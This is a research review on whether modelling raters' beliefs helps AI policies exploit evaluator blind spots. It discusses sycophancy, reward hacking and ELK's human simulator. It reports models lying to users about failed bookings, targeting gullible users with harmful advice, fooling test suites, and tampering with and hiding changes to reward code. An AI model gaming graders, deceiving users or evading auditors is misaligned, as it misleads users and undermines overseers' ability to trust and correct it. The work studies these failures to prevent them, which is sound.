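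*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which Rohin Shah of DeepMind responded to the argument. Shah thought that the amount of human modeling in a system depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. Feedback on how a system reaches its results would add information about people. Shah guessed that this might multiply the information tenfold for a physics system, while admitting that the number was made up, but add only about one percent for a system that does sales or marketing. By the same reasoning, a belief model would add little to what a chatbot has already learned about people, but much more to what a chip-design system has learned.

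How much a belief model adds also depends on why raters are wrong. If they lack a fact, a capable policy could predict their mistake without a belief model, by considering what someone who had seen only the log would conclude. Errors of reasoning are harder to predict. Balog and Bakken's experiments with simulated pupils suggest that capable models are bad at predicting them from a simple prompt, so an accurate model of such errors could contain information that the policy lacks.

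Policies also build models of their evaluators during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied coding tasks with a flawed automatic evaluator. There, visible reward hacking, meaning getting a high score while failing the intended task, appeared only once a direct probe showed that the policy had learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. This makes a separate belief model look less important, since a policy may learn much of the same thing anyway. But if a policy can't hack until it can predict its evaluator, giving it access to a finished model of that evaluator could make hacking start sooner.

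### Auditors with the same blind spots

Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about what happens when people check a system's work. In their example, developers ask a very capable AI system to design a city's public transport. They first test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no model of humans, because a system with one may have produced designs that suit the people judging them but serve passengers worse.

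They call this a loss of independent audits and compare it to an exam. A score is good evidence of what a student knows if the student learned the material, but weaker evidence if the student practiced on past papers, because it then partly measures skill at passing that exam.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, and that auditors approve 95 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. About 90 percent of approved designs are then good. If the system uses what it has learned about auditors to get 80 percent of its bad designs approved, only about 54 percent of approved designs are good, even though the auditors are as careful as before.

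The loss depends on how similar the auditors are to the people in the belief model. A model of raters who watch the front camera would predict an auditor at the same camera quite well, but it would be little use against one who stands at the side or checks the list of installed packages. Developers can therefore recover some independence by giving auditors different evidence from the raters. This is harder for users, who often see only what the system shows them.

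Avoiding human models does not completely remove the problem. If auditors find a flaw, the developers will change the system and try again, and after enough rounds the remaining flaws are the ones auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more often. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related cycle within training, in which developers improve an evaluator and the policy adapts to it, sometimes by hiding the same problem better. According to the survey, this is especially visible when the evaluator is weaker than the policy.

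Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. They describe modeling humans and manipulating them as close together "in design space", so a small mistake could turn a system that does one into a system that does the other. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. Suppose a developer means to subtract the gap from each rating but accidentally adds it. Hovering in front of the camera would then score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while a real grasp would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Naive training would at least give both the same reward. Lang and Forré's procedure is less exposed to this mistake because it never computes the gap separately. If a developer used the believed features in place of the true ones, the result would just be naive training.

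In the conversation with Shah, Garrabrant explained this closeness differently. Garrabrant now worried mainly that overseers looking inside a system would struggle to tell whether it was modeling people or manipulating them, and less that it might suddenly switch from one to the other. Overseers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but Garrabrant saw little hope of distinguishing legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

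Shah agreed that this would be harder but was more optimistic about oversight. Shah mainly argued that people cannot supervise how a system thinks without the system learning something about them, so a ban on human models would also rule out a valuable safety measure. Belief modeling involves the same trade-off, because it improves supervision but lets the system learn more about people. Shah's argument is strongest where developers can keep the belief model away from the policy, because supervision then improves while the policy learns less about people.

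### Reporting what people would believe

The third condition does not seem to require a policy with the goal of deceiving people. A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how ordinary training could produce a system whose answers follow human beliefs instead of the facts. In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the building carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good only because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

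To predict such a video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering in some way. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes that people understand well enough to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator takes the system's own representation of events and puts it into human terms.
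- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on scenes that people understand, so the training data cannot separate them. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. When the building carries out a plan too clever for people to follow, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

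In Lang and Forré's terms, the direct translator supplies λ and the human simulator supplies ε, and belief-aware training needs both. If designers train their source of true features on human labels, they may get a second copy of the rater's beliefs instead. The estimated gap would then be zero everywhere, and the method would revert to naive training with no obvious sign of failure.

Better labels do not clearly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, an observer may well overlook it. But a reporter could check for all hundred and still be limited to what people can understand. It would answer correctly in training and miss a later attack that uses physics no person knows.

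A belief model could help here because it predicts what a human simulator would answer. A reporter whose answers always match its predictions deserves suspicion, but a mismatch alone would not show that a reporter is honest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are more variable or harder to predict. A reporter could satisfy it by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary but still not report what happened.

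Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument does not show that human simulators are likely. Experiments on language models give some reason for optimism. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mallen and Belrose, in which simple probes of a model's internal activity could recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. It trains a second persona inside a model to report what that model represents.

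*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does nearly the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommend. It deliberately gives the model information about evaluators by making the quality of oversight, from poor to good, an explicit input during training. This is meant to let developers later ask for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would want, which depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the imperfect evaluators in training to one who misses nothing.

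### What a corrected reward still pays for

The main objection to this argument is that belief-aware training removes the incentive to exploit the blind spots a belief model reveals. If the correction is exact, the policy gets no reward for fooling raters. Naive training rewards the policy for every blind spot it finds, so on this view developers who refuse to model beliefs are taking the greater risk.

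The reply is that no belief model will be exact. Lang and Forré call the possibility of constructing one the "most precarious assumption" in their practical proposal. Suppose that the belief model has raters recognizing hovering from the side with certainty, when in fact they still half-believe that they see a grasp. They give the side view a score of 0.5, and training solves

0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9 (front)

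h = 0.5 (side).

The result is h = 0.5 and g ≈ 0.94. Hovering, which is worth nothing, now earns about half as much as a grasp.

A successful grasp still earns more than hovering, but hovering is easier. If a failed grasp earns nothing, hovering earns more on average whenever the hand would succeed less than about 53 percent of the time. With a perfect belief model, trying to grasp would earn more on average even with a small chance of success. The error therefore does the most damage early in training, when the hand rarely succeeds and could learn to hover instead.

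Naive training would still be worse with the camera that fools raters, because it gives both behaviors a reward of 0.9. More generally, if raters looking from the side mistake hovering for a grasp with probability q, and the model puts that probability at zero, hovering gets a reward of q and a grasp gets 1 − q/9. The grasp gets the higher reward until q reaches 0.9, where the side camera is no better than the front one. But a different error, of only seven percentage points, was enough to give hovering the higher reward in the earlier example with two cameras close together.

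A corrected reward can reinforce bad work even if the belief model is perfect. If raters never notice security vulnerabilities, as in one of Lang and Forré's examples, their feedback is compatible with a reward function that gives a point for each vulnerability. A policy trained on that function would learn to add vulnerabilities, and the raters would not object.

Optimization can make such errors worse by leading the policy into episodes unlike those used to fit the reward. Lang and Forré note that a return function that seemed accurate beforehand can still produce a poor policy. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects to the assumption that an imperfect reward necessarily selects for a policy that exploits it. Reward strengthens the computations behind behavior that the policy has tried. For example, a hand that learns to grasp before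 it ever hovers might never learn to hover for reward.

The reply from errors shows that corrected training can reward bad work, but not that the belief model helps the policy find the bad work that gets rewarded. In the example, hovering earns 0.5 from either camera because the corrected reward depends only on what the hand does. A policy that studied the belief model would learn that the front camera fools raters, but fooling them no longer brings extra reward. Hovering is still rewarded because of a mistake about the side camera, where the map shows no blind spot.

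The map could still help a policy indirectly. If developers keep collecting ratings and refitting the reward function, a policy could try to earn ratings that lead to higher rewards under a later reward function, though this would take much more planning than hovering in front of a camera. The policy would need to find situations that fool raters more than the belief model predicts, and known blind spots might be a good place to start looking.

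Outside training, a belief model remains fully useful for finding blind spots, because nobody corrects the judgment of a user who sees only part of the work. A policy that aims only to do the task well would have no reason to exploit this, but one that has learned to do whatever its evaluator rewards might. Errors left in the training rewards could encourage that tendency by sometimes rewarding work that only looks good. There is some evidence that models can act on what they have learned about a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes one case in which a model trained to hack rewards treated an implanted belief about its grader's preferred quotation marks as an instruction, although nothing in the task mentioned the grader.

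## Do policies find raters' blind spots without being shown them?

The robot hand learned to exploit its raters' blind spot through trial and error alone. If policies generally find blind spots this way, withholding a model of what raters believe gives little protection.

### How selection finds a blind spot

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the argument in mathematical form. They study the standard version of RLHF, in which the policy seeks a high reward while staying close to the policy it started from. The best solution gives each answer y a new probability

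π_new(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r(y) is the learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes. Any trait that goes along with a high weight exp(β · r(y)) becomes more common, whatever the trait is.

Suppose a policy agrees with a user's false claim in 20 percent of its answers, and agreeing answers receive one unit more reward than correcting ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the share of agreeing answers to about 40 percent. This calculation doesn't represent a rater or a rater's beliefs.

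Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they then sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

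The formula also implies that training does little to promote an answer the policy almost never gives, because it multiplies the answer's existing probability. If a trick that fools raters appears in one answer in a million, a training run that samples 100,000 answers has less than a 10 percent chance of producing it at least once. Someone who understood the raters could work out the trick without sampling.

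Early cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the purpose, came from blind search of this kind. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a program for a boat-racing game that kept circling the same checkpoints for points and never finished the race. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 summarizer that scored well on an automatic metric but wrote barely readable summaries. Neither system had a model of its evaluator. But anyone who watched the boat or read the summaries could see that something was wrong, so these cases are weak evidence on whether blind search can also fool people.

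### What raters reward in sycophantic answers

Much of the evidence about people concerns sycophancy, which means telling them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Raters can reward it because they don't realize the flattering answer is wrong, which is a blind spot, or because they like agreement, which is a preference. A belief model describes only the mistaken belief, and belief-aware training would treat the preference for agreement as one of the rater's values.

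In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters preferred in data that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. The effect of agreement was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

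Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the blind spot. Crowd workers saw a message stating a misconception and chose between a reply that corrected it, with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that defended it. The workers had not written the message, so they had less reason to enjoy a reply that agreed with it. They also could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic reply for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions.

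Later work suggests that how strongly raters favor agreeable answers depends heavily on who the raters are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three human-preference datasets, separating warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavored it. A belief model fitted to one of these groups could therefore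 be wrong about another.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

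OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had used user approval both to help train the model and to help decide whether to release it. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that developers would lose their independent audits if AI systems modeled humans. Much the same thing happened here, with no sign of an explicit model of raters' beliefs.

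The case is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report what effect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had alone. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

Experiments on users have had mixed results on whether approval keeps pushing models in this direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Stanford University (2026) adds that the models endorsed the behavior in 47 percent of prompts describing harmful actions. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to return than those who had talked to a non-sycophantic one, so training on their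 ratings would have rewarded the sycophancy.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already offered 63 percent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. The 1,500 participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so users seem to reward flattery only up to a point. The researchers also found no trend toward more sycophancy over time across 102 other models.

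Their participants were not easily misled either. Among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the ordinary chatbot made more similar choices than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and discount it. This resembles the case in which a rater who knows the policy perfectly rates it correctly on average, however little the rater sees.

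Comparisons between models are less reliable. Two leading benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT, rank the same models in opposite order, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that sycophancy research doesn't test how people perceive the responses, which a belief model would need to predict.

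### Whether preference training is to blame

If models are sycophantic because they imitate how people write, their sycophancy is poor evidence that optimization finds raters' blind spots. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that the model behind Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Training then increased some forms of sycophancy, while picking the best of several answers with the same reward model reduced others.

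In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks in three model families whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the score before preference training was already at least 92 percent of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

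Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviors with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim in the question. Every pretrained model they tested did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, was largely absent in pretrained models but appeared in every model with further training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than their later versions did. The two tests may not measure the same thing, because Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right".

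So optimization probably introduced less of today's sycophancy than the usual account implies. The findings still fit the formula from Shapira and colleagues, because selection acts on behavior that already exists. Pretrained policies already defer to people some of the time, and a reward that favors deference can then make it more common.

### Teaching a model to be convincing

Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether RLHF teaches a policy to fool people about facts, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the second, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection, which have an average of 34 tests each.

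For the questions, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude model of the evaluators predicted their verdicts better than the programs' actual correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49). The policy received the resulting rewards but no explanation of the rule.

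The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

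Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
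| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, raters were wrong more often than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since the program evaluators spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more errors.

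The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, while the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied more on their own tests, which the code often passed. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, and its evaluator easily caught the error.

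As a control, the researchers trained models with an oracle reward, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Judges then rated the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than they had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the larger rise came from flaws in those rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The control is easier to interpret for programs than for questions, because the oracle gave no credit for a good argument. The question-answering model trained with it argued poorly and often left raters unsure, which would lower false positives even if the model had become no more honest.

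A later critique puts much of this in doubt. In their blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They raised problems with all three setups, and when they tried to repeat one with the faults corrected, they found no evidence for the original claims.

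The original paper's description of its training data lists the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument as inputs to the question-answering reward model, but does not mention the passage. If the reward model did not see the passage, it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and would reward whichever sounded better.

The human judgments are still informative because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. A policy can therefore learn to fool people without a model of their beliefs when a badly flawed reward reinforces doing so. Because the replication failed, the study is only weak evidence that competent RLHF usually has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, and on one benchmark it also increased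 empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Learning whom to fool

The policy in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about its individual raters. A chatbot's users, however, often reveal a good deal about themselves and can also rate its responses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a policy learns from such users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

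In one of their four settings, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and hit an error the user could not see. Users tended to disapprove when it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, much as the agent in Lang and colleagues' driver example learned to hide failed installations. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views.

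The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. New behavior could come only from random variation in its answers, yet harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues suggest that their method is good at finding small changes that raise the reward. If each change raises the reward, several of them can lead a policy to a trick it would never have tried at the start. Blind search is therefore less limited than the one-in-a-million example suggests.

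The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in a therapy-like setting reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give such advice to those users and to treat the rest properly. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held with descriptions that did not call them gullible, so the chatbot needed only some cue that correlated with approval.

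The cue matters because harmful advice scores well only with susceptible users. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it scores one point higher than good advice with those users and one point lower with everyone else. A policy that can't tell users apart loses 0.96 points on average by giving harmful advice, so training discourages it. A policy that recognizes the susceptible 2 percent can give harmful advice only to them, gaining a point with each and losing nothing with other users.

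Williams and colleagues note that a policy usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. This limit protects raters, but a belief model could undermine it if the model described raters individually and the policy could find out which rater it would face.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that an AI judge considered harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change, especially when the chatbot targeted few users.

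All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. Evidence from released models suggests a similar but much milder effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question increased unwarranted agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with a different person also increased it, so knowledge of the particular user explains only part of the effect. OpenAI reported that stored memories of users made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

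### From flattery to tampering

A policy that has learned to exploit one evaluator may try something similar on another. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with political flattery. They then gave it access to the code that set its own reward, a situation it had never trained on. It changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those. A model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it.

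Anthropic had built the tasks to reward dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space for planning. According to Anthropic, a model has to be aware of its situation before it can consider tampering, so this was not blind search alone. Williams and colleagues later found that, even without a planned progression of cheating, harmful behavior their chatbot learned in one scenario consistently carried over to similar ones, and often to quite different ones.

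If exploitation spreads like this, training on an uncorrected reward may cause harm beyond the particular blind spots it teaches the policy to exploit. That favors belief-aware training, provided the correction is accurate enough.

### What a belief model could still add

Policies in these studies learned to please and mislead evaluators without an explicit model of what evaluators believe, so developers can't rely on withholding such a model to prevent this. None of the studies compared otherwise identical policies with and without a belief model, so having one could still make exploitation faster, more precise or more common.

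Modeling raters' beliefs probably helps least with weaknesses that policies run into constantly, such as raters' liking for agreement. It could help a lot where the policy would rarely try the right trick and no series of small improvements leads to it, or where raters differ and ordinary training gives no clue about who is judging. It could also help with an evaluator that the policy meets only once, such as an auditor, because trial and error needs repeated attempts.

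Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that uses knowledge of a blind spot only to change the reward, as belief-aware training would, without giving that knowledge to the policy. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors instead.

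Researchers could make the missing comparison with Wen and colleagues' programming task. They could train two copies of a model on the same corrected setup and tell only one that evaluators usually write two or three simple tests. If both came to fool evaluators equally often and equally soon, that would support the view that policies learn blind spots without being told about them. If the informed copy learned to fool evaluators much sooner, or also fooled evaluators it had not trained against, keeping the belief model away from the policy would be worth considerable effort.

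## What policies learn about automated graders

Automated graders now do much of the scoring in reinforcement learning. Test suites check code, while reward models and AI judges score writing. A grader can score the same answer thousands of times without learning or tiring. Researchers can therefore build a grader with known flaws, watch a policy run into them, and question the policy at every stage of training. These experiments provide the best available evidence on whether a policy learns a model of its evaluator through trial and error, and on which flaws it never finds.

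### A test suite with three weaknesses

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang, follows a 14-billion-parameter coding model through training on about 3,200 programming contest problems. The model saw only the problem statements. Its proxy reward was the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. A program could exploit these by faking a match with the expected answer, ending the run early or interfering with the test setup. The gold reward came from a complete test suite and was not used in the main training run. A program counted as a hack if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its gold reward was below 0.1.

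At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same finished programs and asked three questions about each. Does the program solve the task? Would a limited grader, such as an incomplete test suite, probably accept it? Is there a specific way for it to pass despite failing the task? Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. With scores grouped as high or low, the two models' ratings matched 94 percent of the time, and human reviewers' ratings matched theirs 92 percent of the time.

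The three questions test abilities that correspond closely to the parts of a belief model. Judging correctness requires a counterpart to λ (what really happened), and predicting acceptance requires a counterpart to ε (how it looks to the evaluator). Reasoning about the gap means explaining why the program looks better than it is, and that difference causes overestimation error. A policy with all three abilities has in effect learned which flaws the grader misses.

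The abilities appeared one after another, well before hacking became common. The researchers also looked for them in the network's internal activity just before it answered, and found each one slightly earlier there.

| What appeared | Step, from internal activity | Step, from answers or behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about the gap | 96 | 103 |
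| Sustained hacking (at least 25 percent of programs) | – | 164 |

The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65 percent of programs were hacks.

The policy seems to have stumbled on at least some tricks, understood them later and only then come to rely on them. Beigi and colleagues give an example of its reasoning on one task during training. At step 40, the policy was already submitting a program that faked a match, and its reasoning treated the program as correct. At step 80, it expressed doubt that this counted as a solution. By step 140, it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. The same change appeared across a fixed set of hacks. Reasoning that defended them as correct fell from 82 percent of cases at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200, while reasoning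 that acknowledged the failure rose from 11 to 74 percent.

Understanding also predicted future hacking better than current behavior did. Among checkpoints from before sustained hacking, those that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on all three abilities had a hack rate of 37 percent twenty steps later. Those that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low reached only 25 percent.

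A weakness of the questions is that they give the policy the idea that a grader may be limited, so they measure what it can work out from that hint. The hint cannot explain why the policy's scores rose during training, since the questions stayed the same, but it leaves uncertain what the policy knows unprompted. About a third of the exploit recognition that the questions drew out did not appear in the reasoning the policy wrote while solving problems. The policy may have known more than it wrote, or the questions may have led it to something it would not otherwise have considered.

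The researchers found better evidence that the knowledge matters by intervening on the network. They identified directions in its internal activity associated with each ability and removed them while the policy worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks without a grader fell only from 61 to 59 percent. However, the policy also wrote fewer programs that partly solved the problem and passed the flawed tests, and more that simply failed. The researchers conclude that the directions help cause behavior aimed at the grader, but they do not present removing them as a clean remedy.

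Model size also mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly developed the abilities and hacked only 8 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for one with 7 billion. Greater knowledge of the flaws did not always lead to more hacking. A version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions had the highest ability score in this comparison but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models, possibly because of its safety training.

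### When the grader changes

At about step 180, when 40 percent of programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the policy and continued training each with a different reward. They did not tell the copies about the change. For three copies, they patched two of the weaknesses and left one open. Within 60 steps, hacks that exploited the open weakness made up between 49 and 61 percent of programs. The copies' answers about that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before their behavior shifted.

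Another copy received the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and eventually to 3 percent, but its ability to recognize and explain hacks stayed almost the same. After 80 steps, the researchers switched it back to the flawed test suite. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Hacking may have returned quickly because the policy had kept its model of the grader, but ordinary selection could also explain it. Three percent of programs were still hacks, which makes a quick return much easier. By the formula Shapira and colleagues use, raising a behavior from 3 to 25 percent requires multiplying its odds by about 11, compared with about 33,000 when starting from one program in 100,000. The policy could therefore have recovered the habit quickly even if it had lost the knowledge of why it worked. To separate the explanations, researchers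 would need to remove that knowledge, leave the hack rate at 3 percent and see how fast hacking returned.

A copy trained on random rewards lost the ability within 70 steps, and its score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level of an honest policy. Training on the gold reward had no such effect, perhaps because judging correctness and anticipating tests also help with writing good programs.

Any method that works by correcting the reward, including belief-aware training, can stop a policy from exploiting an evaluator's flaws but still leave it able to recognize the same flaws elsewhere. This limitation matters if the policy later interacts with a user or auditor who has the same flaws.

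Beigi and colleagues caution that their results come from coding tasks scored by tests, with a small set of weaknesses they had chosen in advance. They do not claim that a model of the grader is the only cause of hacking. They also found that checkpoints with higher ability scores gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but both increased during training, so the correlation may not be causal.

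### Flaws that training missed

The policy in the coding experiment found all three weaknesses. Policies do not always do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an AI judge that scored answers against written criteria. The total reward was

clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b was 1 if a second judge detected a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of words, a blessing or good wish, praise of the answer itself, or a specific layout. The researchers tested each feature in two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

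Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, at very different times.

| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Did not appear |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
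| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Layout | – | Did not appear |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Rewarding good answers would tend to make self-praise less common, which works against the bonus. A feature that already accompanies good answers becomes more common as they do. Within each kind of task, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

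Wang and colleagues suspect the two missed biases involved features too rare for the policy to find by chance. Health answers rarely have the required layout, and answers to formatting instructions rarely contain a blessing. They did not test this explanation, and longer training might have uncovered both biases.

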